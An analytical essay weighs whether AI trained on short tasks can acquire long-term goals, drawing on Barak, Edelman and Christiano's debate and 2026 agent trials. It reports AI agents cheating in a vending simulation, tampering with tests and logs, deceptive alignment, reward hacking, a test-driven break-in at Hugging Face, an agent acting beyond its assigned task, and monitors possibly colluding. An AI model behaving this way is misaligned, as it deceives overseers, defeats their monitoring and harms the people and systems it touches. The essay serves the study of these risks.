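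Simulations allow longer tests. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs an imaginary vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. The simulation includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times the leading score. That figure does not come from a human trial.

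Some models also cheated. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in a competitive version of the test, Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, behaved better but earned less, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Its honesty may not be why it earned less, because it also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, which Andon Labs lists among its robotics tests. But a board that judged an AI executive by profit alone could easily reward cheating, which gives boards a better reason than prejudice to distrust AI executives.

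AI agents running real businesses have had mixed results in 2026. Andon Labs gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full authority over a café in Stockholm, and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes strong early trade. Komando.com's *World's first AI store manager* (2026) reports that another agent, Luna, received $100,000, leased a shop in San Francisco, negotiated with suppliers and hired human staff. By September, according to Slashdot, the shop was losing money fast and had no customers when a reporter visited.

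Newer models did no better at starting companies from nothing. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a contest that Andon Labs began on 30 November. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The agents had bank accounts, web hosting and email, and they could create further agents, but they could not send unsolicited sales messages. All 15 businesses lost money. Astra came first with no sales and an average loss of $89. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists one business, Same Day Funeral Programs, that made two sales and lost $503.

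These failures make Barak and Edelman's doubts about AI executives look reasonable, but the trials provide little evidence about their reason for those doubts. The agents failed at everyday tasks such as finding customers and refusing bad deals, not at predicting the distant future. Three days is also too short to judge a new company, and a human founder might well have lost money too. None of the trials included the contest that Barak and Edelman proposed between an AI executive and a human with AI advisers.

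## The AI programmer: can training on short tasks produce long-term goals?

Writing software is one of Barak and Edelman's main examples of a short-term job, because people can test a program as soon as it is written. If AI programmers can become very capable without acquiring goals that reach beyond the next program, that counts against Hypothesis 2, that in some key domains only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. Claims 4, 5 and 6 are about whether the way developers train AI makes such programmers likely.

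### Rewards that come too late

Claim 4 concerns a system that takes a series of actions and receives a reward only at the end. If every action carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, so reinforcement learning has few rewards to learn from. A system that gets each step right with probability *p* completes *H* steps with probability *p*^*H*. At 99 per cent per step, it completes 100 steps 37 per cent of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts.

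According to Barak and Edelman, AlphaZero avoided the worst of this problem because chess allows few legal moves and a program can return to an earlier position to try something else, which it cannot do in the real world.

Barak and Edelman conclude in Claim 5 that some powerful systems will learn from short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word, even if people later use them for long projects. They don't expect learning on the job to make much difference. A worker who reads ten pages a day sees about 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a year, while a future AI might train on a trillion. They equate a trillion tokens to 5 million years of work, though their own figures give 500,000.

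In the LessWrong discussion, Barak asked Christiano whether the current way of building AI was "almost in direct contradiction to long-term goals". A system with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, needs roughly 100 billion adjustments, so developers need results they can score quickly. Christiano agreed that this would hold AI back at complex skills that can only be judged over long periods. But he thought a system could learn a lot about the long run from short tasks, as language models already had, and that a little extra training might then make it pursue a distant goal.

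The arithmetic behind Claim 4 also gives less protection as systems improve. A system that gets 99.9 per cent of steps right completes a 1,000-step task 37 per cent of the time, and cutting the error rate tenfold makes feasible tasks about ten times longer. The same improvement can make reinforcement learning on whole tasks practical. A beginner that gets 90 per cent of steps right would earn a reward on a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts, too rarely to learn much. If training on short objectives first raises its reliability to 99 per cent, it earns a reward on more than a third of attempts. Developers can also run a program in a copy of its environment as often as they like, which makes programming closer in that respect to chess than to running a company.

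### The exchange about AI in 2026

In 2022, a commenter asked Barak whether he was predicting that AI in, say, 2026 would be unable to work mostly on its own for long periods, and offered to bet against him. Barak answered that such a system would be made of pieces that each make short-term progress people can understand. A self-driving car could cross the United States by splitting the trip into many small drives. Its developers would not train it by repeatedly sending it out and rewarding it only when it reached Los Angeles.

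The commenter expected at least some training on whole tasks, and doubted that the resulting systems would be easy to interpret. According to another reply in the thread, a little of this training would produce systems that take familiar, human-like steps more competently. The training would become dangerous if developers penalised individual steps they disliked while still rewarding success, because the system could learn to disguise what it was doing.

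AI has since become able to do much longer tasks. METR, which evaluates AI systems, times skilled professionals on software tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it is predicted to complete half the time. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives horizons of two seconds for GPT-2, 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for o3. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Its author, a METR researcher, had made forecasts for software engineering in January 2026 that looked much too conservative a month later. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

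METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, and that AI agents usually finish much faster. The tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer, and agents do worse on messier work. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks.

METR's results also show where the simple formula fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. If its failures were random slips, it should have completed most tasks of about that length on some attempts and failed on others. But on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Some tasks were beyond its ability, and more care at each step would not necessarily have helped.

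In 2022, Barak predicted that training might stay at a "sweet spot" far shorter than the planning needed to take over the world, because longer training costs more and produces a weaker signal. The pace of progress so far gives this little support. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It expects slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. A slowdown would fit Barak's view that longer training becomes expensive, but we still don't know at what horizon it would become too expensive to continue.

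Systems can also work well beyond the length of the tasks they were trained on. Tillman (2026) reports that some models now keep improving when they use far more computing power on a task than they used on any task in training. This supports Claim 5, since training on short tasks can produce powerful systems, but it also means that such training does not limit a system to short tasks.

Barak's forecast about interpretable steps has held up only in part. Models often write out reasoning that people or other AI systems can read. But *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that, without writing down any reasoning, GPT-6 Astra can probably do tasks that take people 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028. Models can therefore do longer stretches of work that nobody can inspect, though these remain much shorter than the projects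 AI can complete.

A program that takes a person two days to write is still a product that others can test, so writing one does not make an AI programmer a long-term system in Barak and Edelman's sense. It is harder to say whether training on such tasks could give a system goals that extend beyond those tasks.

### Faulty tests and endless "blah"

Claim 6 is that short-term training will reliably produce a long-term goal only if pursuing that goal correlates with doing well on the training objective. Barak and Edelman illustrate this with an AI programmer that earns a reward when its code passes a set of tests. Suppose that, once in use, it also writes the tests for its future work. It could write a faulty test, accept a low score now, and pass easily from then on.

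Barak and Edelman argue that an AI trained on short tasks would not learn to sacrifice its score on one task to gain more on later ones, because training rewards each task separately. In an invented example, an honest system that earns 0.8 points per task would collect 80.8 points over 101 tasks. A system that scored zero on the first task, but used it to guarantee full marks on the rest, would collect 100. But a system rewarded one task at a time learns to prefer 0.8 points to zero on the current task, and has no reason to add up its future scores.

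Their second example is a language model that repeats the word "blah". Suppose a model loses log₂(1/*p*) points for each word, where *p* is the probability it gave to that word. In ordinary text, a typical word might have a probability of one in eight, so the model would lose 3 points. An unexpected "blah" might have a probability of one in 4,096, and the model would lose 12. After ten of them the pattern is obvious, and if each further "blah" has a probability of 99 per cent, the model loses only about 0.015 points for it. Over 1,000 words, the model would lose 3,000 points on ordinary text and about 134 on endless "blah". A system that chose its words to maximise its total score would therefore repeat "blah".

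GPT-3 doesn't do this, because it was trained to predict the next word of texts that people had already written. Its predictions during training didn't affect the words that followed, so it couldn't use them to make later words easier to predict.

This explanation works for next-word prediction, but reinforcement learning on whole tasks changes the incentive. If developers reward a finished program, an early action that makes the final test easier to pass can earn a reward, even if it looks wasteful at the time. Barak and Edelman's argument still applies between tasks, as long as what a system does in one task cannot affect its reward in another. But as developers train systems on longer tasks, the training can reward planning over longer periods.

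Kosoy questioned the assumption that a trained system will pursue its training objective. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people care about many other things. Selecting for success at short tasks might likewise produce a system that treats those tasks as a means to a long-term goal. Barak called this a very interesting technical question, and he and Christiano disagreed on it more than on any other.

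### Correcting misbehaviour too late

Christiano described two ways in which training could accidentally produce long-term goals. The first begins with a company judging its AI programmer by running the code and seeing what happens. This is often far more informative than reading the code and asking for an explanation, especially if the programmer knows more than its supervisors. But rewarding results also rewards code that hides faults, alters logs or fakes user reports. Christiano's wild guess was a 40 per cent chance that such tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same techniques.

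The danger he had in mind arises when the company discovers some tampering weeks later and takes the obvious step of labelling it as bad behaviour and training the system against it. The system might learn not to tamper, or it might learn to tamper only in ways that nobody will later discover. In the second case, it has to consider what people will find out in the future, so correcting a short-term fault has given it a longer-term goal.

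Selection could have the same effect without any such lesson. Christiano imagined that 95 per cent of systems have short-term goals and tamper whenever it benefits them, while 5 per cent have long-term goals and behave well for now. If each inspection removed nine in ten of the tamperers and none of the others, then after two inspections about one tamperer and five systems with long-term goals would be left out of every 100 original systems. The inspections would have reduced visible misbehaviour but raised the share of systems with long-term goals from 5 to 84 per cent.

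Edelman objected that companies would have to ignore the problem Christiano described. He argued that a company employing a badly aligned AI would suffer much as it would from a dishonest employee, whereas climate change is hard to stop because polluters bear little of the harm. He also doubted that AI could hide its tampering so well that no harmful effects came to light.

Christiano agreed that tampering would probably hurt profits, and did not expect AI to be very good at it until it was trained to be. But a company can often make a costly problem disappear quickly with a little more training, without finding out whether the cause is gone. The incentives Edelman describes would therefore lead companies to act, but not necessarily to choose a remedy that works.

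Barak proposed dividing the work among several AIs. One would suggest a feature and name the measure it should improve, such as page load time. Others would write the code, test it, release it and evaluate the results, each trained for its own job. People could then judge the outcome without understanding every line of code. He would also avoid training systems on the work they do for customers. An AI programmer would then resemble a consultant with thousands of years of experience hired for one project.

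Christiano liked the approach but was unsure how far it would work. An AI that gets credit for finding serious faults has a reason to exaggerate them, and the AI that wrote the code has a reason to explain them away. He compared the human supervisor to a layperson judging a dispute between two senior Amazon engineers who care only about looking good that day. He thought good results in human companies come from trust built up over years. Christiano could accept a 75 per cent chance that this would turn out not to be a problem, but thought 99 per cent would be hard to defend. Barak preferred not to put probabilities on such events.

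Simple measures do make it harder for an AI to justify bad work with a clever argument. They do less against an AI that can interfere with the measurement, because a loading time being easy to read doesn't help anyone notice that it is false.

### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

Christiano's other route is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training because that serves a different goal. Training changes a system whenever it performs badly. Almost any long-term goal would therefore give a system a reason to perform well now, so that training left the goal intact, whereas only a narrow range of short-term goals would lead to good performance. Tests cannot easily distinguish the two kinds of goal, because the behaviour is the same. Christiano called the idea speculative but plausible, and gave about a 25 per cent chance that it would become a serious problem resistant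 to simple fixes.

Edelman thought that training would usually favour the short-term goal. A system that aims directly to do the task can improve over millions of examples, while a deceptive system has to work out each time that doing the task well serves its hidden purpose. He also argued that Hypothesis 2 requires deceptive alignment to happen "extremely consistently", because if even some powerful systems had only short-term goals, people could use those systems.

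Christiano agreed that inconsistent deception would be much better, and thought it more likely, particularly if developers tried to prevent deception. But people would still have to identify the safe systems. If systems that honestly pursued reward constantly tampered, companies might also reject them as unreliable and keep the deceptive ones, which cause no visible trouble. Edelman's argument shows that loss of control is not inevitable, but it is less reassuring for someone who has to choose between two systems that behave identically.

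### Harm without a long-term goal

A system may not need a long-term goal to do serious damage. One commenter expected short plans, such as breaking into computer networks, which would not require one. Another described a system whose only goal is to make one number in its computer's memory as small as possible before its current task ends. This system would never plan a takeover in advance, but if it had gained enough access through ordinary work, it might seize control of its computers to change the number directly.

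In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation found that hundreds of agents took part, and that they seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored. MINT's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) adds that the agents coordinated, but also clashed and duplicated one another's work. This looks more like many systems pursuing an immediate goal than carrying out a long plan. The evidence about motives is imperfect, since the AI systems that helped analyse the records repeatedly left out evidence and were overconfident.

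An agent with a harmless, short-term goal can still act more broadly than its user expected. Schneier on Security's *July 2026 Archives* (2026) describes how Willison asked Anthropic's model Fable to track down a stray scroll bar in a web application. Fable found the bug, but along the way it opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool and set up a local web server, none of which he had requested.

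Barak and Edelman accept that short-term AI carries many risks, so these cases don't refute them. The cases do weaken the assumption that limiting a system's horizon also limits what it will do to reach its goal. A break-in is far from a takeover, because an agent whose only goal is a test score has no reason to keep power once the test is over. This difference would matter less if the damage were irreversible.

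### Barak's later views

Barak now works on alignment at OpenAI as well as teaching at Harvard, so he has a professional stake in the question. He still thinks of AI more as a tool than as a rival. His 2023 post *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* compares GPT to a machine that supplies the strength while a person steers. His optimism now depends less on the limits of planning and more on how current models behave.

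Barak writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that AI abilities are still improving exponentially and that alignment is improving too, but not fast enough for the higher stakes. Developers have not fully solved dishonesty or reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its developers intended. He considers it perhaps the best news that models show no very significant scheming or collusion, so developers can use some models to monitor others.

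In comments on LessWrong in 2026, Barak explained why he trusts this arrangement. Developers regularly have one copy of a model monitor another, although a professor would be unwise to let one twin supervise the other's exam. He argues that this works because current models basically do the task in their instructions. A copy told to report on another copy's work will do so, and developers can add monitors if they want more certainty. If models had their own agenda, 100 monitors might all conspire with the agent they were watching.

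He named two developments that would undermine this. Models might start behaving in ways that only persistent long-term goals could explain, and those goals would be the same whether the models were doing a task or monitoring it. Or developers might replace many separate copies, each with limited information, with a single system that talks to everyone and remembers everything. He wants evaluations and monitoring to detect the first, and thinks the second would be a bad idea.

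The Hugging Face break-in is a partial test of his view. The agents coordinated, but they were all taking the same test, and there is no sign that monitors with different instructions joined them. According to MINT, OpenAI said that systems for monitoring the agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI was not running those systems during the tests.
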